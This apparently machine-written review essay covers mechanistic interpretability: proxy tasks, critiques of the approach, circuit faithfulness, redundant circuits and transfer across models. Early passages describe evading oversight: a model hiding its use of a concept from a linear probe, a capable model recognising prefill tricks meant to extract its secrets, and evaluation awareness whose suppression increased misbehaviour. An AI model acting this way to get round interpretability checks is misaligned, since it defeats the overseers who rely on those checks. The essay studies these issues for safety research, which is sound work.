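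The team proposes to keep asking how the task could differ from the goal, and to test methods on different kinds of data. This is sensible but incomplete, because researchers can check only for the differences they think of. A commenter on the announcement described one they might miss. Researchers can extract secrets from current models by writing the first words of the answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the models continue. A more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter proposed teaching a current model about the trick and then testing the method again. In reply, the team accepted artificial models for narrow questions like this, but preferred real models for open exploration.

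Training can also stop a measure from tracking what it was meant to track. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that a developer might use a linear probe to detect a concept and penalise the model whenever the probe finds it. If the concept helps the model do its task, training may move it to a different direction in the activations. The probe then no longer finds the concept, so the penalty appears to have worked, but the model still uses it.

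Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret, as work on evaluation awareness shows. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Astral Codex Ten points out that the intervention could have removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. The steering vector might also cause misbehaviour directly. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but says researchers must check for it. The team also recommends tuning the vector only to suppress awareness, never to produce more misbehaviour, because researchers are trying to measure the misbehaviour rate.

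### Turning a circuit into a prediction

A researcher who wants to understand a mechanism can still use a proxy task, since a falsifiable prediction counts as one. For example, some of the team's members had proposed that refusal, when a model declines a harmful request, depends on a single direction in the activations. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, this formula removes it from an activation $x$:

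$$x'=x-(r\cdot x)\,r .$$

With $x=(3,4)$ and $r=(0,1)$, the result is $(3,0)$. If the claim is right, the model should stop refusing after this change, and it did.

Circuits can produce similar predictions about prompts, as the IOI circuit did for sentences that repeat both names. The team wants this kind of evidence because anyone can check the result without using interpretability terms. By contrast, a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when the explanation helps nobody predict what the model will do.

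The prediction also has to be hard to satisfy by accident. Many changes to a model's activations will stop it from answering questions, so finding one is weak evidence that the change represents ignorance. In the work on invented answers, the researchers found the relevant features without searching for anything related to refusing to answer, so they consider the features' later effect on the model's answers more convincing.

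Nanda distinguishes between insights that are true and insights that are useful. A successful prediction is evidence that a circuit explanation is true, but the explanation is useful to the team only if the behaviour it explains bears on a North Star. The IOI prediction meets the first standard but has no obvious connection to safety. A circuit for recognising safety tests could meet both standards if researchers used it to predict which changes to a test would stop the model from recognising it as one.

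### What the argument depends on

The team says two beliefs matter most to its argument: that the priority is making AGI go well, and that research should pay off within about ten years. It thinks either belief is enough to support some of its approach. It gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, but argues that feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years away.

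The argument can hold even if complete reverse-engineering is possible. A researcher who expects it to succeed in 15 years could still prefer proxy tasks if dangerous systems might arrive in five. Someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks has less reason to choose a North Star, though the team would still urge them to test their ideas on objective tasks.

The team argues that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good with proxy tasks. This is the least certain part of the case, because it depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The team calls ambitious work one bet among several and does not claim that it is useless or should stop. The team also denies that it changed course to prove its worth to Google.

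The team disagrees more sharply with ambitious researchers about how to judge their progress. It wants complex methods to show their value on proxy tasks, just as simple ones do. Gao would accept intermediate tests of how complete and exact an explanation is, even if nobody can use it yet. A method that needs ten years to mature might look like a failure for nine of them under the team's rule. But researchers who rely on Gao's tests could spend those nine years improving a number that turns out not to matter, as the team believes it did with SAEs.

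### Whether the approach would discourage fundamental science

A commenter whom others call Richard started one of the longest discussions under the announcement. He argued that people who choose research by its expected impact, especially within ten years, tend to miss important discoveries. His examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had developed them. Richard regards ambitious interpretability as an attempt at this kind of science. He fears that pragmatic work will become engineering, or just a way to produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He later clarified that he considers pragmatic work more principled than much other work on AI safety.

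Another participant, Rohin, replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, and that several of these together could prevent a disaster without a deep theory of intelligence. Rohin and Richard disagree mainly about whether that can work. Richard thinks engineering might reduce the risk, but that relying on it means relying on luck.

The team concedes part of Richard's point. It says that undirected research may produce the most important insights, that some of the field should pursue it, and that the team's members disagree about how much to do. The team argues only that researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it. That is plausible, but the team offers no count of projects or comparison of results to support it.

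*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a related case using the history of glassmaking. In 1600, the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, made lenses for spectacles, which were obviously useful. Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that could reveal ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau argues that AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, because researchers can take apart a second kind of intelligence.

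A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised example is closer to the team's exploratory projects, in which researchers can follow an interesting question before they know what it's good for. Bau and the team differ more about the purpose of the research than about how to do it. Bau would keep asking his questions even if the answers had no use, whereas the team would want a link to making AGI go well.

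The strongest evidence against rigid time limits comes from inside the pragmatic camp. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during research. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then could they ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team accepts that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere. It attributes the success partly to Lindsey's judgement and to his early access to new frontier models, which most researchers don't have.

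### Whether the score displaces understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger Yogesh argued that the approach combines two incompatible standards, whether researchers have learned something about a model and whether they have improved a result such as the detection of deception. Work on a model's internals is slow and laborious, but researchers must compare it with easier methods that ignore the internals. Yogesh expects them to keep only the projects with better scores, including some that explain nothing, and to drop projects that explain something but lose to a simple baseline.

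The team's announcement had already answered part of this by requiring comparisons with simple baselines when a project offers a new method, but being less strict when it offers an explanation. A project can therefore succeed by improving understanding, without beating another method. Venhoff and Arcuschin needed to test what they had learned from comparing two models with KL divergence, and they did so with their combined model. They did not need to show that KL divergence was the best way to make the comparison.

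The worry still applies to explanations of behaviour with no clear link to safety, which fail the team's standard however accurate they are. Funders and reviewers who find a score easier to judge than an explanation could also adopt the team's preference for measurable results without its allowance for understanding. That would be a predictable mistake in applying the approach.

Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model might add things the activation does not contain. Yogesh concludes that the method could fail as both an explanation and a safety tool. A good proxy task could help show whether it works as a safety tool. Researchers could train a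 known secret into a model, then count how often the descriptions reveal it and how often they report secrets that aren't there. But good results would not explain how the describing model works, so Yogesh is right that a method can succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

### Whether the search for circuits was a mistake from the start

Seven months before Nanda's team made its announcement, Hendrycks and Hiscott went further than the team did in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They questioned the assumption that a model's reasoning consists of specific processes that people can grasp. They compared large models to the weather, since both are complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and meteorologists don't predict rain by following every molecule.

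Their main argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out many unusual cases, and those are often where the risks arise. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

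Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a model, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. The Chinchilla study took months, and the components it identified worked less well after a slight change in the format of the questions. They describe the returns from this work as "roughly nonexistent".

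The compression argument is strong against the hope of summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker against circuits, because each circuit is meant to cover only one behaviour. People also use explanations they can't hold in mind, such as the source code of a large program, by looking up the part they need.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative. They favour representation engineering, a method of finding patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to strengthen or weaken traits such as honesty. A single direction for honesty leaves out even more detail than a circuit does. They could reply that developers can measure whether the intervention works without explaining the model, which is also the reasoning behind proxy tasks. The steering vector for evaluation awareness fits their approach well.

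Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Nanda's team mainly about what to conclude from the record. They would plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail, while the team keeps ambitious work as one bet and counts some unexpected discoveries as real successes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends judging such claims one by one instead of dismissing the whole field. By that standard, poor results from saliency maps are little reason to reject work on circuits, but the Chinchilla result is directly relevant.

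Unusual cases also remain a problem for the team. It suspects that networks combine a prominent, human-readable structure with a long tail of messy rules, and it is willing to leave the tail unexplained. That is reasonable if dangerous behaviour such as scheming depends on the readable structure, but if it depends on the messy rules, a method could succeed on many proxy tasks and still miss it.

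## Does an extracted circuit show how the model does the task?

Extracting circuits one task at a time helps researchers understand a model only if a circuit that reproduces a behaviour also shows how the model produces it. Researchers usually cite a high faithfulness score as evidence that it does. Experiments from 2026 showed that very different circuits in the same model can score equally well, and researchers disagree about whether such circuits describe different mechanisms.

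### Two subgraphs with the same answers

Suppose five heads write to the logits in the name-choosing task. The table shows how much each head adds to the difference between the right and wrong names' logits, first on every prompt for the task and then on average over comparison prompts with no right answer.

| Head | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
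| Comparison prompts | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the task prompts, the total is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 4. The total is still 4 if only A and B are kept and the other heads are set to zero, or if only C and D are kept. Each pair is also necessary, since removing it from the full model leaves a total of 0, and removing either head from a pair changes that pair's total. Both pairs therefore pass the usual tests of a circuit, although they share no heads.

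If A and B find the right name by its position, while C and D check which name is repeated, the two circuits suggest different algorithms. The model adds the two circuits' results and then subtracts 4, which neither circuit shows.

The scores also depend on the kind of ablation. The two circuits no longer look equally good if the researcher replaces the missing heads with their averages over the comparison prompts. A and B then score 4 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5, or 125% of the model's total, and C and D score 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, or 50%.

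Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found this kind of sensitivity in the IOI circuit. Replacing the parts outside the circuit with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole nodes instead of edges. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which specified edges at particular token positions, had a median score well over 100%. They concluded that other ablation choices might have led researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm.

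The choice between testing nodes and testing edges can matter even more. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the search did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on a set of edges for a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could appear almost perfect.

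Formal hypothesis tests can make the standard of evidence more explicit by stating a null hypothesis, for example that a circuit does no better than random subgraphs of the same size. If that were true, the circuit would beat all of 100 random subgraphs only about once in 101 attempts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) credits Shi and colleagues with proposing statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality in 2024. Makou and colleagues cite the 2024 work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

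But passing a test against random pairs of heads would not show that a circuit is the only one. In the example, only two of the ten possible pairs, A with B and C with D, match the model's total when the other heads are set to zero. Both would correctly pass as unusual, so the researcher would still have two explanations.

### Searching for circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the mask-training method that sets everything outside a circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same edges again. They measured the overlap between circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ as

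$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|} ,$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

For the IOI task, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

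The penalty explains only part of the difference. Without the penalty, two IOI circuits found from different random starting points overlapped by only 18.5%. Other methods were unstable too. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, the circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so this variation comes from the method.

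The two IOI circuits look more alike when compared by nodes, with an overlap of 64.2%. But this is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because each circuit contains about 70% of the model's nodes, and two random sets of nodes that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues' own ablations cast doubt on their claim that the circuits are separate mechanisms, each able to support the task and all active during normal operation. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the circuits worked independently, the model should have kept working with the remaining one, unless the 96 shared edges were essential. Similarly, in the five-head example, C and D give the right answer when everything else is zero, but not when A and B are missing and E still opposes them.

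A much smaller circuit can get the right answer in a way the model does not. Chen and colleagues found that three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. The edges run from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. No edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every position. In the original IOI circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it copies. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so equal attention should lower the logit of "John" more and leave "Mary" as the answer.

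This explanation is inferred from the list of edges, but it would account for the result. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and works against the right answer. The three edges would then be a shortcut that exists only because the ablation changed where the head attends.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, two subgraphs behave alike whenever their contributions have nearly the same sum. Suppose 40 edges each contribute a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 658,008 ways to choose five of them but only 51 possible totals, so many of these choices must share a total.

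The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, whose counting argument is weaker for a whole task because the totals must match on every prompt. The proof treats each head's or MLP layer's output as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ subsets of any one size. If each prompt had 51 distinguishable totals, 27 prompts would have more combinations of totals than there are subsets, and the argument would no longer guarantee a match. Two subgraphs with the same total could also both be wrong, so the proof also assumes that they stay close to the full model.

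Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's output can also rule out many of the alternatives, but not all of them. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the IOI task with two training goals. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, they averaged 320 edges and had 35 in common. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, they averaged 499 edges and had 226 in common.

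### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can also pass the usual tests because the model depends on the circuit's components for almost everything it does. To check for this, Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

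For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit then consisted of the nodes selected for at least half of the prompts. They set these nodes to zero and measured the effect on 200 other prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, then $A$'s specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B .$$

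For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits in turn lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is only 1 point. The addition circuit matters to addition, but hardly more than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

The table shows how much of a prompt's circuit the task's circuit typically covered, along with the average specificity gap. Li and Subramani scored nodes with two methods and ran the experiment on whole components, then on individual neurons.

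| Units | Scoring method | Share of a prompt's circuit covered | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were similar across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but most of the important neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller test on one Gemma model, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

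The low specificity comes largely from MLP layers. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, 26 of them MLP layers, so removing such a circuit probably disables most of the model's MLP layers, which would impair performance on almost any task. The low specificity is a good reason to distrust circuits that consist mainly of MLP layers, but it is weaker evidence about circuits such as the original IOI circuit, which contains only attention heads.

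The two scoring methods also produced different circuits for the same task. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who compared circuits by their components could therefore learn more about the scoring method than about the task.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Circuits may look unstable because researchers average over prompts that the model handles differently. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, refines Franco and Crovella's search for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. ACC++ needs one run of the model and no second prompt.

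ACC++ first uses singular value decomposition to write the head's query-key product as a sum of simple parts, or channels. Each channel pairs one direction in the stream at the current position with one at the position the head reads from. Each candidate signal is what one component wrote along one channel at one position. ACC++ then works as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit.
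2. For each head among them, use integrated gradients to estimate how much every candidate signal contributed to the head's attention weight.
3. Remove the signals with the largest contributions, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the earlier heads that wrote those signals.

Step 2 measures attention weights instead of scores because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all positions. A signal that adds 2 to every position's score does not change where the head attends, so it should get no credit. The original method used a linear approximation, which selected more signals than necessary.

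Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, divided equally across 15 sentence templates and two orders of names. The right answer comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") and second in the BABA order ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to").

The circuits formed groups, which Franco and colleagues call prompt families. The main division was between the two name orders in GPT-2 small and between sentence templates in Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and design. Gemma-2 2B had no clear division of either kind. The groups were clearest when the comparison included the channels that carried the signals, and comparing only components or edges missed much of the difference.

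In GPT-2 small, the name mover head 9.9 appeared in the representative circuits for both name orders, ABBA and BABA, but the signals it received pointed in partly opposite directions. On a BABA prompt, four earlier heads marked the right name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final position, which led head 9.9 to attend to that name. On an ABBA prompt, where the right name came first, head 9.9 used more general signals about structure and position.

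The descriptions are less certain than the difference between the two sets of signals, which does not depend on the descriptions being right. A judge model used each description to tell texts that strongly activated the signal from random ones, and its median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit from one family of prompts would work on the other.

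### Whether different edges do different work

Makou and colleagues centred their study on this kind of transfer test. They used a copying task, which induction circuits perform. The input is five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct output is the target. They divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

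ACDC selected different edges for different word-frequency bands, but also when the search was repeated for the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap between circuits was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Changing the band therefore changed the selected edges only slightly more than repeating the search did.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges that they classed as specific to one band, then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others:

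$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the original band}} .$$

In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the original band and 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 point. Efficiency in the other models ranged from 81% to 96%.

These figures probably overstate how well edges specific to one band transfer. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, but Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to have included some that several bands share, which would help on all of those bands.

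Other results support their conclusion more directly. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the accuracy that the edges common to all five lacked. Circuits also worked equally well on data from three repeated extractions for the same band, even when as few as 21% of their edges appeared in all three extractions. The common edges included most of the previous-token and induction heads expected for this task.

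Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for less frequent words were 92.1% accurate on more frequent ones, but accuracy was only 71.7% in the reverse direction. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred broadly, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and those for more frequent words usually transferred better.

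They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The circuit tests detected differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for word frequency more credible, although it does not show that the tests would detect subtler differences in a language model.

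### Where the findings conflict

Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, while Makou and colleagues find one. They disagree partly because they define a core differently. Chen and colleagues require an edge to appear in all 20 circuits. When Makou and colleagues applied a similarly strict rule to the largest Pythia model, the core kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, but it recovered almost all of it when they accepted edges found in most conditions. A majority rule suits redundant edges better, because a search may keep either of two equivalent edges when only one is needed.

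The results for GPT-2 small are also more compatible with a common core than the stated conclusion suggests. When Chen and colleagues reduced their IOI circuits to 11 shared edges, those edges still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. No single edge of the three-edge circuit was necessary, but when the search had to avoid all three, it found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy only if the researchers treated the two name orders as separate tasks. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the two orders involve different signals, though the zero ablation makes it uncertain whether the circuits show the model's normal computation.

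There is a deeper disagreement about head 9.9. Franco and colleagues treat its different incoming signals as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two orders. Makou and colleagues see the same result as similar to their own, in which different structures carry out the same function. Both could be right at different levels of detail, because the head moves the correct name to the end of the sentence for both orders, but different signals direct it to that name. The copying experiment cannot resolve this, because its circuits do not separate token positions or the signals inside a component.

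Successful transfer is also hard to interpret. Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks depend on many of the same components, so a circuit might transfer because it contains general-purpose components. The copying experiment partly addresses this concern, since its common core included the expected induction heads and random edges hardly helped. But it shows only that the common edges are enough for several kinds of input, and researchers may not have identified every step.

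### The case for still using circuits

None of these researchers recommends abandoning circuits. Chen and colleagues consider their circuits meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them the mechanism for a task. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating each extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This is practical for small models but takes a lot of compute, as their own extractions took about 736 GPU-hours. Franco and colleagues propose studying families of prompts instead of whole tasks and choosing one representative circuit for each family.

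Li and Subramani point out that a model may reuse the same components across tasks because they perform generally useful operations, such as retrieving an earlier word. This reuse could help the model handle unfamiliar tasks. A component common to many circuits would then be worth studying, even though it could not explain what distinguishes one task from another.

These replies convincingly defend using circuits as evidence, but they do not justify treating one circuit as a complete explanation, especially if the researcher ran one method once and reported only the circuit's faithfulness.

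### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could extract two circuits with little overlap and work out what each computes. They could then write new prompts for which the two explanations predict that the intact model will give different answers.

The three-edge circuit is a simple example. If the model chose the name that appears less often, it should be wrong about half the time when both names appear twice, because it would have no basis for choosing. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts of this kind, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name only 23.4% of the time, so it cannot rely only on counting names. Someone would still need to run the three-edge circuit on the same prompts to check that it fails as expected.

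The test would swap circuits between the two name orders, ABBA and BABA. Researchers would keep only the ABBA circuit's signals while the model answered BABA prompts, then do the reverse. In both cases, they would match each signal to its role in the sentence. If each circuit worked only on its own order, and adding random signals did not help, the model would have at least partly separate mechanisms for the two orders. If both circuits worked equally well on both orders, the differences between their signals would matter much less.

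Researchers should also test the extraction methods on a model with two known mechanisms that are active on the same prompts, as in the five-head example. In the cue experiment, only one rule applied at a time. With both mechanisms active, researchers could see whether a method recovers one, both, or an arbitrary mixture that gives the right answers. They should also run the low-overlap search on a copy of GPT-2 small with shuffled weights, which cannot do the task. If training a mask still produced an accurate circuit, the search would be creating a mechanism that the model never used.

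## Do findings from narrow tasks and small models carry over?

Even a correct account of a circuit covers only one task in one model. A circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small might carry over to a larger model doing the same task, to prompts with different wording, or to another behaviour, such as keeping track of who owns what in a long story. There is fairly good evidence that some findings carry over to larger models. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is mixed, and there is almost none on other behaviours.

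### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

In 2023, when most circuit research used models about the size of GPT-2 small, Lieberum and colleagues tried the same methods on Chinchilla 70B, which has about 600 times as many parameters. They wanted a task with a simple algorithm that only a large model could do, so they studied how the model turns its answer to a multiple-choice question into a letter. On MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects, the 70B model picked the right letter 68% of the time. The 7B model managed 26%, against 25% for guessing. Its score rose to 32% when the researchers scored it by which answer's text it rated most likely, so it could identify some answers that it couldn't turn into letters. On questions that only asked which option matched a given word, the 70B model was still the only one to beat chance.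 Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen too few multiple-choice questions, not that the step is inherently hard.

They first measured how much each component directly favoured the right letter over the average of the four. If a component writes the vector $f$ to the final position, $w_k$ is the vector that converts the stream into the logit of letter $k$, and $c$ is the right letter, the effect is

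$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{S}\Big(w_c-\tfrac14\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}w_k\Big)\cdot f ,$$

where $S$ is the number by which the model normalises the stream. A component that adds 1 to the logit of the right letter and 0.2 to each of the others has an effect of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct effects. That figure is not a share of the model's performance, and it leaves out components that act through others. But when Lieberum and colleagues patched in all 45 outputs from a question with a different right answer, the model largely switched to that answer. When they patched one component at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain why.

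The heads fell roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. A second group attends about equally to all four letters, and a third attends mostly to the same letter whatever the answer. The last group seems to strengthen information already at the end of the prompt. Most of the 13 MLP layers also favour only one or two letters. The model's general skill therefore comes partly from components that could not do the general task alone.

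The correct letter heads get their information from earlier heads that attend to the text of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues traced this link but did not verify the whole circuit.

### Three dimensions, and what happened with new letters

The researchers then asked what the correct letter heads look for. They collected each head's query at the end of the prompt and its keys at the four letters, over 1,024 questions. Splitting each vector into its average and a remainder gives four terms:

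$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k .$$

The first two terms are the same for every letter, so they cannot affect which letter a head selects. Of the other two, only the last carried much information about the correct letter. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed that three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys. When the researchers kept only these three, the heads worked as well as before.

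The number three is less surprising than it sounds, because the keys formed four clusters, one per letter, and four points with their average subtracted span at most three dimensions. The more informative result is that these three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough for the model to choose between A, B, C and D.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". If so, the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the negative log probability of the right letter). The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were closer to their averages. Since the attention score is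 a product of query and key, halving each one's difference from its average would cut the useful term to a quarter. The heads thus seem to combine a general sense of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers also tried the numbers 1 to 4, but Chinchilla did badly with those, so little can be concluded about the heads from that test.

The important components were largely the same on the simpler word-matching questions, which is some evidence that the account holds for multiple choice in general. Lieberum and colleagues give no evidence about whether it holds for ordinary text.

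This study showed that the usual methods can find important components in a large model. It could not show that a small model's circuit predicts a large one's, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. Later studies of large models have often used other units or methods, including learned masks in CodeLlama-13B, attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and neuron circuits in Qwen3 32B. One of their results relevant to transfer between models is that features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fell into the same kinds of groups on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

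### One algorithm, changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested transfer across size more directly. They used Pythia models, each saved at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and checked the behaviour of two larger ones.

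The heads known from earlier work appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads did not keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. A head that helped to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost that function late in training, just as another head gained it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

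To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI circuit at many of the snapshots. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have supplied the same input. For example, if ablating all the heads before the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating the S-inhibition heads' input alone lowers it by 1.4, the score is 70%. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scores were generally above 50% and stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

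The match was not exact. The smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Some heads lower the logit of an already predicted name. In GPT-2 small they work against the right answer, but in Pythia they help because they mainly suppress the wrong name. A score a little over 50% means other mechanisms may also contribute, and this test covers only the algorithm researchers already knew.

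The result is less general than the paper's title because all the models share one design and one training set, and because the tasks are so simple that every model except the smallest ended up about equally good at them. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which models could solve in more ways, may show a different pattern.

### Head circuits in three models of similar size

Three 2026 preprints by Yongzhong Xu compare models from different developers: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. The preprints share an author and a method, so they don't independently confirm one another.

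*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) selects heads by where they attend, ablates them, and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. For induction, it found a small set of heads, usually three to six, that mattered in every model tested, from one with 51 million parameters up to the three largest. This supports the idea that induction heads are common, but the test was weak for the larger models. They predicted the right token on only 1% to 5% of the test sequences before any ablation, so they had little accuracy to lose.

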